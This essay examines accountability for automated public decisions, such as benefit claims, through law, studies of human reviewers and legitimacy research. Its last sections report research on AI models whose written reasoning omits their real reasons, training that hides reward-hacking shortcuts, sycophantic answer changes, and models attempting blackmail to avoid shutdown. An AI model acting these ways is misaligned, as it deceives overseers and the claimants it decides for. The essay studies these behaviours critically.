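Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which make up most of Denise's claim. Even so, the department could probably rely on an exception for decisions that the law authorises in the public interest, since the 1998 Act already allows a computer to decide.

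Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Denise is better placed on paper than a claimant who can only write to a complaints address, because the department must have a person look at her case if she asks. But the government that runs the program will also have a large say in how much that person must do.

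### American courts

American claimants have no federal equivalent of Article 22. They rely on the Constitution's guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The courts based the right to a welfare hearing in *Goldberg* on that guarantee.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human judges to limit the influence of software on sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not test the program's accuracy because the company that made it kept its method secret. The court ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It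 also required the report containing the score to carry written warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The trial judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

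In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a Texas school district had dismissed teachers partly because of scores that a company's software calculated from their pupils' test results. School officials made the final decisions, but neither they nor the teachers could check a score, and the district would not promptly correct a mistake because changing one teacher's score might change others. A federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed. He also thought the company could keep its calculations secret, because the remedy for a policy that depends on secret calculations is to drop the policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

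These rulings do not formally conflict, since Loomis's score was supposedly only one of several considerations. But the Wisconsin court treated the presence of a judge as the safeguard, while the Texas judge asked whether the person who lost could find and correct a mistake. Only the Texas judge's approach protects Denise if the reviewer is careless.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Researchers can test human review by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how many get past the reviewers. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. That half scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The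 trial was small and nobody's health was at stake, but the participants were trained professionals who were free to ignore the advice, as the oversight rules assume.

Bias is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis, because a reviewer can't see it in a single file. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of similar quality but different apparent race. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose each group about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, making hiring or lending decisions in an experiment, were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

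Motivating people to check automated advice helps, but bad advice still misleads them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some and wrong on others. In their first experiment, people with a correct chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without one, and people with a wrong chatbot did 15 points worse. In a later experiment, payment and feedback improved people's answers, but faulty advice still made them less accurate. Jacob Beck and colleagues found in 2025, with 2,784 participants checking AI labels on images, that people who had to correct the errors they flagged let more errors through. An official who can approve a decision with one click but must write a page to reject it has the same incentive to let errors through.

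The results are better where the human has information the machine lacks. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, but following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, so human review can improve on the tool alone.

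Older studies help to explain the difference. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They also had the call itself and other records to go on. Victoria Angelova and colleagues reported in 2023 that when American bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done. The 10 per cent who did better seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A 2024 synthesis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in Hill's *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone.

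### The trouble with rare mistakes

Most of these experiments use far more errors than a good program would make. This probably flatters the reviewers, because someone who finds nothing wrong in two hundred files is unlikely to read the next one closely. There is also a problem that attention cannot cure. Suppose a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. Reviewing every case reduces the number of errors only if

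*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Suppose an automated system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 12 errors and introduces 49, so 57 decisions are wrong after the review, up from 20. To reduce the number of errors, she would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the correct decisions.

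Now suppose she reviews only the cases in which someone complains. If 50 people do, including 15 of the 20 whose decisions were wrong, she corrects 9 errors and wrongly changes about 2 correct decisions, which leaves about 13 errors. She is no more skilful than before, but the files she reviews are more likely to contain a mistake, and the people who complain also supply new evidence, such as a letter from Denise's neurologist. The figures are invented, and claimants whom the program wrongly paid would not complain. Still, a right to demand a review can make decisions more accurate where compulsory sign-off makes them less so, and it is much closer to answerability.

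### A human to blame

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests people cannot do. He thinks such policies are worse than useless, because they let agencies adopt faulty or controversial software on the assurance that a human will be watching. *Loomis* fits his complaint. Nobody showed that judges could give a secret score the right weight, but the ruling let courts keep using it because judges were given written warnings.

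Before an agency buys the software, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This institutional remedy would catch a bad system earlier than any appeal, but it would not replace appeals. A legislature can approve an excellent program that still misreads the report on one of Denise's good days, and the agency would then need someone who can correct the error. Green's argument is strongest against review that agencies offer instead of evidence that the system works.

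In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human reviewer of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had control. Much of the public blame fell on them, although the automation had helped leave them unprepared. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

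The driver was at fault, but the example still shows how a system can formally satisfy the institutional reading while sending questions to the wrong person. Champagne and Tonkens wanted a general or a president to accept the blame for autonomous weapons in advance, which would at least put it on someone who could have stopped the project. A junior official who approves stopped payments has usually not agreed to take the blame. If Denise's complaint ends with a reprimand for that official, the people who set the targets and chose the program have not had to explain anything.

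### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

All this might suggest that the law should stop requiring human decision-makers. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that nobody has given a general justification for a right to have a human make the state's decisions. He considers four possible justifications. Human decisions might be more accurate overall, but often they are not. People have an interest in taking part and in getting reasons, but software can allow both, and many human decisions involve neither. State action should be reasoned and fit the individual, but officials rely on generalisations too. Automated decisions might harm society at large, but this doesn't show that each person has a right to a human one. Huq would instead let people enforce in court a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which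 would cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

His argument is persuasive about first decisions. If an accurate program awards Denise the benefit within an hour, it is hard to see what she loses by not waiting three months for an official. His argument is less persuasive about what should happen after a claimant objects. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to challenge such decisions that does not depend on showing that a human should have made them. Calibration also concerns groups. If a program is well calibrated, then, for example, about 80 per cent of the claimants it gives an 80 per cent chance of being ineligible are ineligible. If it gives 1,000 claimants that score, about 200 of them will qualify, and each of those 200 needs someone to look at the evidence about her.

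Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price add in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as justifying the outcome, treating the person with dignity, or slowing the process down. They complain that lawmakers seldom specify which purpose they want a human to serve. Huq could answer that a program might eventually justify outcomes better than officials do. That is possible, and it would also weaken the case for a human at the appeal stage. For now, though, the law allows a reviewer to be questioned, disciplined and ordered to reconsider, and these are the parts of Bovens's definition that go beyond explanation.

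### What a reviewer would need

Opponents of autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013 and diplomats are still trying to define. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if the morally important facts were different. Its conduct must also be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible.

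A benefits program could satisfy both conditions without anyone reading Denise's file, because the traceable person might be the civil servant who designed the program. The idea suits the institutional reading and is a sensible standard for a whole system, but it does not give her a person who can answer for her case. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) come closer to what she needs. They hold that accountability requires understanding that fits the job, access to the evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. They add that an organisation that had a duty to acquire the knowledge is not excused by lacking it.

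Of these, access to the evidence is probably the easiest to get wrong. Hill imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves it. An important doubt can disappear along the way even though each does competent work. In Denise's case, the assessor might write that she walked 200 metres that morning but that her symptoms vary. If the summary keeps only the distance, a reviewer who reads nothing else will agree with the program and be unable to tell a tribunal why the variation did not matter. The reviewer has to see the original report and whatever Denise has sent in, and it would help if she formed a view before seeing the program's answer. She also needs to know what the program does badly, so somebody has to collect its reversed decisions and show them to her.

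The Australian department was sending out 20,000 Robodebt notices a week. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff. An agency that wants to save most of its staff costs will not pay for that. If it still demands a human check on every case, its reviewers will become the button-pressers Asaro warned about, approving files they have had no time to read. It would do better to give an hour to each person who objects, and to check a random sample of the other cases for mistakes that nobody complains about.

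The reviewer must also be free to disagree. If she has to meet a quota, or needs permission to overrule the program but not to agree with it, her signature is weak evidence of what she thought. The agency can test the review by slipping in files it knows to be wrong, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the review isn't working, and the agency can publish the figure. To answer to Denise, and not just to her own manager, the reviewer would have to hear Denise, give reasons under her own name, and appear before the tribunal if it called her.

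Even then, she could answer only for how she handled one case. If she found the same mistake in fifty files, she would need someone with the power to change the program or switch it off. The AI Act requires a stop button or something like it, but a junior official is unlikely to halt a national benefit on her own judgement. The people senior enough to do so rarely read the files, so the agency would need to require them to reply when a reviewer reports a pattern.

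## Do people see decisions made by machines as legitimate?

Whether Denise ever asks for a review depends partly on what she makes of the letter. Some people who lose accept the result, and others decide that the office cheated them. The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure gives them a voice and officials treat them with respect. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, he argues that threatening people costs a lot and does little to make them accept the decisions of police officers and judges. He thinks authorities do better by appealing to people's own values, so that people defer willingly. Tyler uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy.

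Tyler and a colleague, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural fairness into how an authority decides, including whether it hears people and stays neutral, and how it treats them, including whether it earns their trust and shows respect. For courts, the second part seems to matter more. According to *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, the public's view of a court's legitimacy depends most on whether its judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they listen or stay impartial. This suggests that the program in Denise's case will have trouble seeming legitimate, because it can accept her evidence and treat every claimant alike but will struggle to convince anyone that it is concerned about her.

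### A judge who barely looks

The largest recent test is *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. They thought an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a judge saw the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge hardly examined the case.

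Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes people accept a bad system. Agencies that want public approval at the lowest cost would choose this kind of review.

Bringing back a human judge closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Yet at an earlier stage of the research, which the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarises, Black participants objected less than White ones to a court with no human in it. One possible explanation for both results is that people who expect less from human judges lose less when a machine replaces one and gain less when the judge returns. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a similar pattern in American research by Kim and Peng. Participants generally preferred human judges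 to AI, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

Other studies mostly agree about mixed decisions. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both. Participants rated the AI judge lower than the human on procedure and on how it treated the parties, but rated the combination much like the human. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* reports a nationally representative experiment in Kenya by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, in which people considered a chatbot law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's. The Kenyan result is useful because most of this research has studied people in rich Western countries.

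But this finding is fairly new and does not hold everywhere. In 2023 Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach, who also worked on the 2026 experiments, published *Fair governance with humans and machines*, about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Langenbach explains in a video that people in that study thought a decision fairest when a human made it with an algorithm and stayed closely involved. A 2025 review, *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, cites a study in which people trusted judges who relied on their own expertise more than judges who used AI. The review also reports over 70 per cent support for using AI for auxiliary tasks in courts, so people seem to distinguish between AI that helps a judge and AI that influences the verdict.

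### Reasons, even empty ones

Officials often decide benefit claims without meeting the claimant, so the letter matters more to Denise than a judge's manner. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2026, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested refusal letters on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read three refusals. An asylum seeker could not move to a centre near his sister, a mother did not get a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a student did not get into a master's course. Half saw letters signed by an official, and half saw letters that described the decision as fully automated. Some letters gave no reason, and the others gave one of four kinds of reason.

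Averaged over all the letters, participants rated the automated decisions 0.42 points lower on a seven-point fairness scale. The reasons made a bigger difference. The table compares each letter with an official's letter that gave no reason, using Henning and Langenbach's estimates.

| What the letter explained | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.58 |
| That the decision followed the applicable regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
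| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Why this applicant lost | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

If the program told Denise why she lost and the official did not, people would probably think the program's decision was fairer. When both letters gave a reason specific to the applicant, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and for the university application it almost disappeared.

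The second row is more troubling. Adding a statement that the city had followed "the applicable regulations" to the mother's letter raised the ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though it gave her no information, since every public office is supposed to do that. A similarly uninformative sentence could have given the Robodebt notices the same advantage.

Other research supports the value of explanations. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use, in two Dutch experiments with 717 and 1,005 participants. Any kind of explanation increased trust, and people who got one were more likely to follow the system's recommendation. An earlier study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), looked at cases where government software refuses a visa or flags someone for suspected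 welfare fraud, and compared letting outsiders inspect the algorithm with explaining the decision. Explaining increased trust, while access to the algorithm did not prove important. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues confirmed the effect of explanations but found that access mattered too. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* records the replication's outcome as mixed.

Measures aimed at the general public have done less to make decisions seem legitimate. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), surveyed people about government algorithms, varying the importance of the decision, the safeguards, the data and the errors. Their companion study of companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), found that notices and impact statements generally did not make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Companies and public offices may differ, but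 the contrast with the German letters is suggestive, because there people responded to a reason about the applicant's own case, which the answerability condition also requires.

### What people object to

Early researchers thought people rejected decisions made by machines because machines lack minds. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked letting machines make these decisions, even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. This public view is close to the understanding condition.

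Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a judge or an algorithm, described as highly competent, rules against a man. Depending on the version, he is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the judge's on a seven-point scale, and the gap was about as wide for the camera as for ten extra years in prison. If people mainly wanted a judge who understood the defendant, the gap should have been wider for the prison sentence.

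A second experiment, which gave 5,086 Americans only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. In some versions John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and reasoning he could follow raised them by 0.30, with about the same effect for the algorithm as for the judge. As a result, an algorithm that offered both was rated about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

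Chen and colleagues also estimated which beliefs accounted for the gap. Doubts about accuracy explained 29 per cent of it, doubts about thoroughness 27 per cent, doubts that the decision-maker understood John's perspective 12 per cent, and doubts that John had a voice only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on an assumption that Chen and colleagues admit they cannot check. Someone who feels that a procedure is unfair may call it inaccurate for that reason. People doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it was very accurate, so a department that publishes good test results may find that claimants don't believe them.

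The four beliefs account for about 70 per cent of the gap, and none of them concerns blame. Participants did not have to consider whether anyone would answer for the decision. The 2026 experiments come closer to testing whether that matters, because a judge who spends a minute on a file adds little accuracy or thoroughness but does take responsibility for the result. The judge still closed the gap, which may mean that people want somebody to hold responsible, or equally that they find a human presence reassuring. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the reviewer in every version and varying whether she has to defend the decision before a tribunal.

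### Does the aversion fade?

In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 42 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable to use a computer's risk score in parole decisions and 56 per cent did not. Later experiments still found an aversion to machine decisions in the United States in 2020 and 2021, in Germany by 2024, and in studies from 2025 and 2026, after chatbots had become common. But the countries, cases and questions differed, so nobody can infer a trend from the figures.

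The closest evidence on familiarity comes from the German letters. Participants who knew more about a procedure, or had more experience of it, thought the decisions were fairer. But they were familiar with applying for daycare or a university place, not with automated decisions, and Henning and Langenbach did not show that experience caused the higher ratings. They also cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones, for example in traffic enforcement. People may lose their aversion to automated decisions in one field and keep it in another.

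If doubts about accuracy cause much of the aversion, better machines should reduce it. Courts now have some reason to take language models seriously. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored the sympathetic details, which swayed the judges. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on which state's law should govern an accident. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, though the judges again paid little attention to the law.

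Yet if Tyler's research is right, people who go to court want more than a correct application of precedent. They also want a judge who seems to care about them, and many would think better of a judge who was moved by a defendant's story. The model's strict adherence to precedent could therefore persuade lawyers but not the public. However, the accident case suggests that people cannot rely on human judges for sympathy.

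Acceptance can also be measured by what people choose when their own money is at stake. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), the association advertises cost savings that start at 35 to 45 per cent, but the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. That is weak evidence of aversion, because the service was new and both sides must agree to use it, which people in a dispute seldom find easy. The service also doesn't test whether people accept a machine deciding alone, because a human arbitrator issues the final award, though the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* acknowledges that cynics expect these arbitrators to rubber-stamp the AI's draft.

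### What approval can justify

These findings matter to an agency because, if Tyler is right, claimants who think a procedure unfair will be less willing to cooperate with it, and even an accurate program could cost the agency more than it saves. We can also use the experiments to correct philosophers who claim to speak for ordinary people. Anyone who says the public regards a hearing before a machine as worthless has to explain why John's hearing improved the algorithm's score as much as it improved the judge's.

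But the findings cannot show that a decision is rightful, as the empty sentence about applicable regulations shows most clearly. It raised the ratings without giving the mother anything she could check or dispute. If approval were enough, the city could have made its decision more legitimate by adding meaningless words. The participants were also judging somebody else's refusal, and most of them had nothing to lose. Denise might find a courteous letter much less persuasive when her rent was due.

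Beetham's theory gives attitudes a larger role because it ties legitimacy to the subjects' own beliefs, but even under this theory, approval alone does not make power legitimate. Suppose people accept a program because an official checks it and they think officials catch mistakes. If the checks catch almost nothing, the department cannot justify its power by that belief, however many people rate the program as fair in a survey. Participants in the 2026 experiments knew that some reviews were brief, but they may not have known how little a brief review achieves.

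People's attitudes can count more directly against a practice when an act is wrong because of what it expresses. Sparrow (2016) argues that sending a robot to kill people shows contempt for them, and his argument depends on what most people take such an act to mean. The experiments on courts and daycare do not test this, since a decision can seem unfair without seeming contemptuous. Bigman and Gray's studies are more relevant because they included military decisions, and participants were averse to machines making the decisions even when the outcomes were good, so the aversion isn't just a fear of mistakes.

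But if people object because they believe that machines cannot think or feel, the objection will last only as long as the belief. Chatbots that talk fluently about grief may weaken that belief even if they feel none. People might also come to accept killing by robot if an officer briefly approved each strike, as the participants accepted a judge who barely looked. Sparrow's argument would then condemn only the attacks carried out while people still thought such attacks contemptuous. A government could even cause this change by using the weapons until the public stopped minding. Darwall's argument would be unaffected, because on his view a person can have the authority to demand an answer even if no one, including her, still expects one.

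## Could an AI system answer for its own decisions?

Suppose the department lets Denise put her questions to the program itself. According to premise 3, a computer program cannot answer for a decision, so she would be wasting her time. That premise needed little defence when Sparrow wrote about killer robots in 2007, since no weapon could discuss a bombing. Language models can now explain a decision and reply to objections. If they can do everything an answerable official does, the strict reading of the answerability condition no longer rules them out. On Bovens's definition, an actor must explain its conduct, take questions about it and face possible consequences, and a system might do only some of these.

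### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. The program could send Denise that text, which would contain far more explanation than the Robodebt notices did. But it would help her only if the reasoning influenced the decision.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that put the right answers in a predictable position or attributed an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations never mentioned the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Another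 study in the review found that models built to reason before answering were much more faithful than other models, though it tried only one kind of hint on one test.

How faithful a model's written reasoning is depends partly on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the text tends to be faithful when the model cannot reach the answer without it. In other cases, the model can keep writing as if it were still working out the answer long after it has reached one. Benefit claims probably include both kinds of case. Adding up Denise's points takes several steps, but a model that has learned from a million old files might arrive at a refusal from the first few lines of a report and then write three paragraphs to support it.

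Training can also make a model leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the written reasoning. Words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

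In a comparable run without this pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, an ability that would make omissions easier.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of a model's written reasoning to the reward signal and had affected two other models. The report of the error does not show how much the reasoning changed. A benefits department could deliberately do something worse. If it rewarded its program for letters that drew few complaints, training would favour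 the reasons claimants found hardest to dispute, whether or not those were the reasons for the refusal.

A tribunal can test the reasons given for a decision whatever caused it. But people also use those reasons to work out what would happen if the facts were different, so it matters whether the reasons were the real cause. If the department tells Denise it refused her because she can walk 200 metres, she expects a different result once she can't.

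*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, tests that expectation. Language models decided whether patients qualified for clinical trials and gave reasons for each rejection. The researchers then altered each rejected patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the case again. The best system reversed its rejection in 65.0 per cent of cases and the worst in 26.6 per cent. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9 to 57.7 per cent. A clinician judged about a fifth of a sample of the altered records invalid. Even if every invalid record was among the failures, excluding them would raise the best rate only to about 81 per cent.

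The system may have left out some of its grounds for some refusals, which would make its reasons incomplete rather than false. That doesn't help the patient, who can meet the condition in her letter and still be refused again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, proposes a similar check for written reasoning in general and suggests that developers could train models to pass it. Such training seems safer than the penalty in Google's run, because it would reward a match between reasons and decisions, whatever the reasons were.

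### Changing the answer for a good reason

Kun points out that most people who design accountable AI concentrate on requests for information and the responses to them, and often leave out any debate. One model for auditing AI, based on interviews with experts and a review of 435 auditing tools, has seven stages but no explicit place for discussion.

Chatbots may agree with users too easily to fill the gap well, although they seem suited to it because a user can argue with one for hours. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten language models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with remarks like "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell. Newer models may be steadier, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

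A program that gave way to anyone who objected would suit Denise, but it would not be answering her. Its second decision would be no more based on her illness than its first, and claimants who were too ill or too polite to insist would get less than those who insisted. Human institutions also give way without answering, as the Australian department did when it dropped Masterton's debt in the hope of ending her lawsuit.

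An auditor would have to keep the case the same and vary the objection to tell whether the program is responding to the objection's merits or just giving in. The program should change its decision if Denise sends a letter from her neurologist explaining that she can't repeat the walk, but not if she only writes back that she is certain the decision is wrong. The auditor would need to count both kinds of failure, because a program that always changes its decision, or never does, would pass half the test.

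The clinical trial researchers built a system called VERDICT that should handle real objections better. It uses a language model only for reading and writing. The model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions, reads the patient's record, and labels each condition as observed, assumed or unknown. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision. A related solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. This design ensures that the stated reasons determine the decision. A doctor who disagrees with an assumption can change it and run the case again.

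People can question VERDICT's decisions, and it was still more accurate than its rivals. Using GPT-4.1, it classified 90 per cent of 552 cases correctly, against 88 per cent for the best rival. The patient records were synthetic, and a panel of AI models supplied the "correct" answers for that set, some of which a clinician checked. VERDICT was also more accurate on a second set, which had official human judgements.

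This design would suit a points scale like Denise's. She could see that the program had assumed she could repeat a 200-metre walk, and she could challenge that one entry. But a language model would still have to judge whether she can cook to an acceptable standard before the solver could run, and the solver would not detect a mistake in that judgment. On the second set, VERDICT's answer differed from the official one 59 times. Thirty-one of those cases came from the way it filled in missing information, and only ten from misreading the text. The hard part of Denise's claim also involves missing information, because the report on her good day doesn't record what happened the next morning.

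She also could not get far with the kind of question that Waldron thinks citizens may ask, such as why the rules treat multiple sclerosis as they do. A program could set out the history of the rule and the arguments on each side. It has no authority to defend the rule on the department's behalf or to promise a change. (The official who drafts her letter has none either, which is why she would ask her MP.)

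### Punishing a machine

Sparrow thinks machines cannot be responsible mainly because it is hard to see how they could be punished. To hold someone responsible, he argues, is to treat them as a fit target for blame or praise, and so for punishment or reward. He says an army could dock any wages a machine earned, lock it up, restrict it through its programming, send shocks through the electrodes that detect damage, or destroy it. These measures might satisfy people's wish for revenge. But on the most plausible theories, Sparrow says, punishment has to make the offender suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering from any of them.

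For Sparrow, a machine can be punished only if its suffering could move people to sympathy or remorse. It would not be enough for engineers to identify some internal state and call it suffering. A grieving relative who asked whether the machine had been punished for dropping the bomb would not accept that its gears lacked oil, or that it could no longer log on to play chess. If it turned out that another weapon had dropped the bomb, the people who had punished the innocent machine would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something.

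A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and people would have duties towards it. This defeats the purpose of building it, because armies want such weapons so that they can fight without losing soldiers, and destroying this one would kill a soldier. Likewise, if a benefits office could really punish a program for what it did to Denise, it could also wrong the program, for instance by scrapping it to save money. Sparrow believes machines will never reach this point, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

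This is a strong argument against putting a robot on trial in place of a general. It is weaker against the idea that a system could be accountable in Bovens's sense, because the consequences he has in mind need not be punishments. Officials mostly answer for their mistakes by losing their posts or having a tribunal reverse their decisions, and nobody assesses whether they have suffered enough.

### Consequences without suffering

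A sanction can aim to repair the harm, remove whoever caused it or deter the next offence. The department can repair the harm by returning Denise's money, whatever the program is like. Removal also works on a system that feels nothing. Dismissing a corrupt judge mainly protects the people who would have come before him next, and withdrawing a bad program protects claimants in the same way. Kun treats rewards and punishments as tools for steering future behaviour, and so holds that any judgement against an AI system should lead to an update. On that view, programs may be easier to deal with than officials, because one correction can reach every copy at once.

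Withdrawing or retraining a program looks like control rather than accountability. An official who knows that a tribunal may overrule her has a reason to read the file properly, but the prospect of repair does not change how a boiler runs. These measures count as holding a program to account only if the prospect of them affects what it does beforehand.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that an AI system could answer for its own decisions. They say that AI agents already pursue goals over long tasks, and that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid harmful behaviour if the legal response would, on balance, set back its goals. As evidence that agents can have goals of their own, they cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The prospect of removal can apparently influence a system's behaviour,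 but in those experiments it led to the kind of behaviour that sanctions are supposed to prevent.

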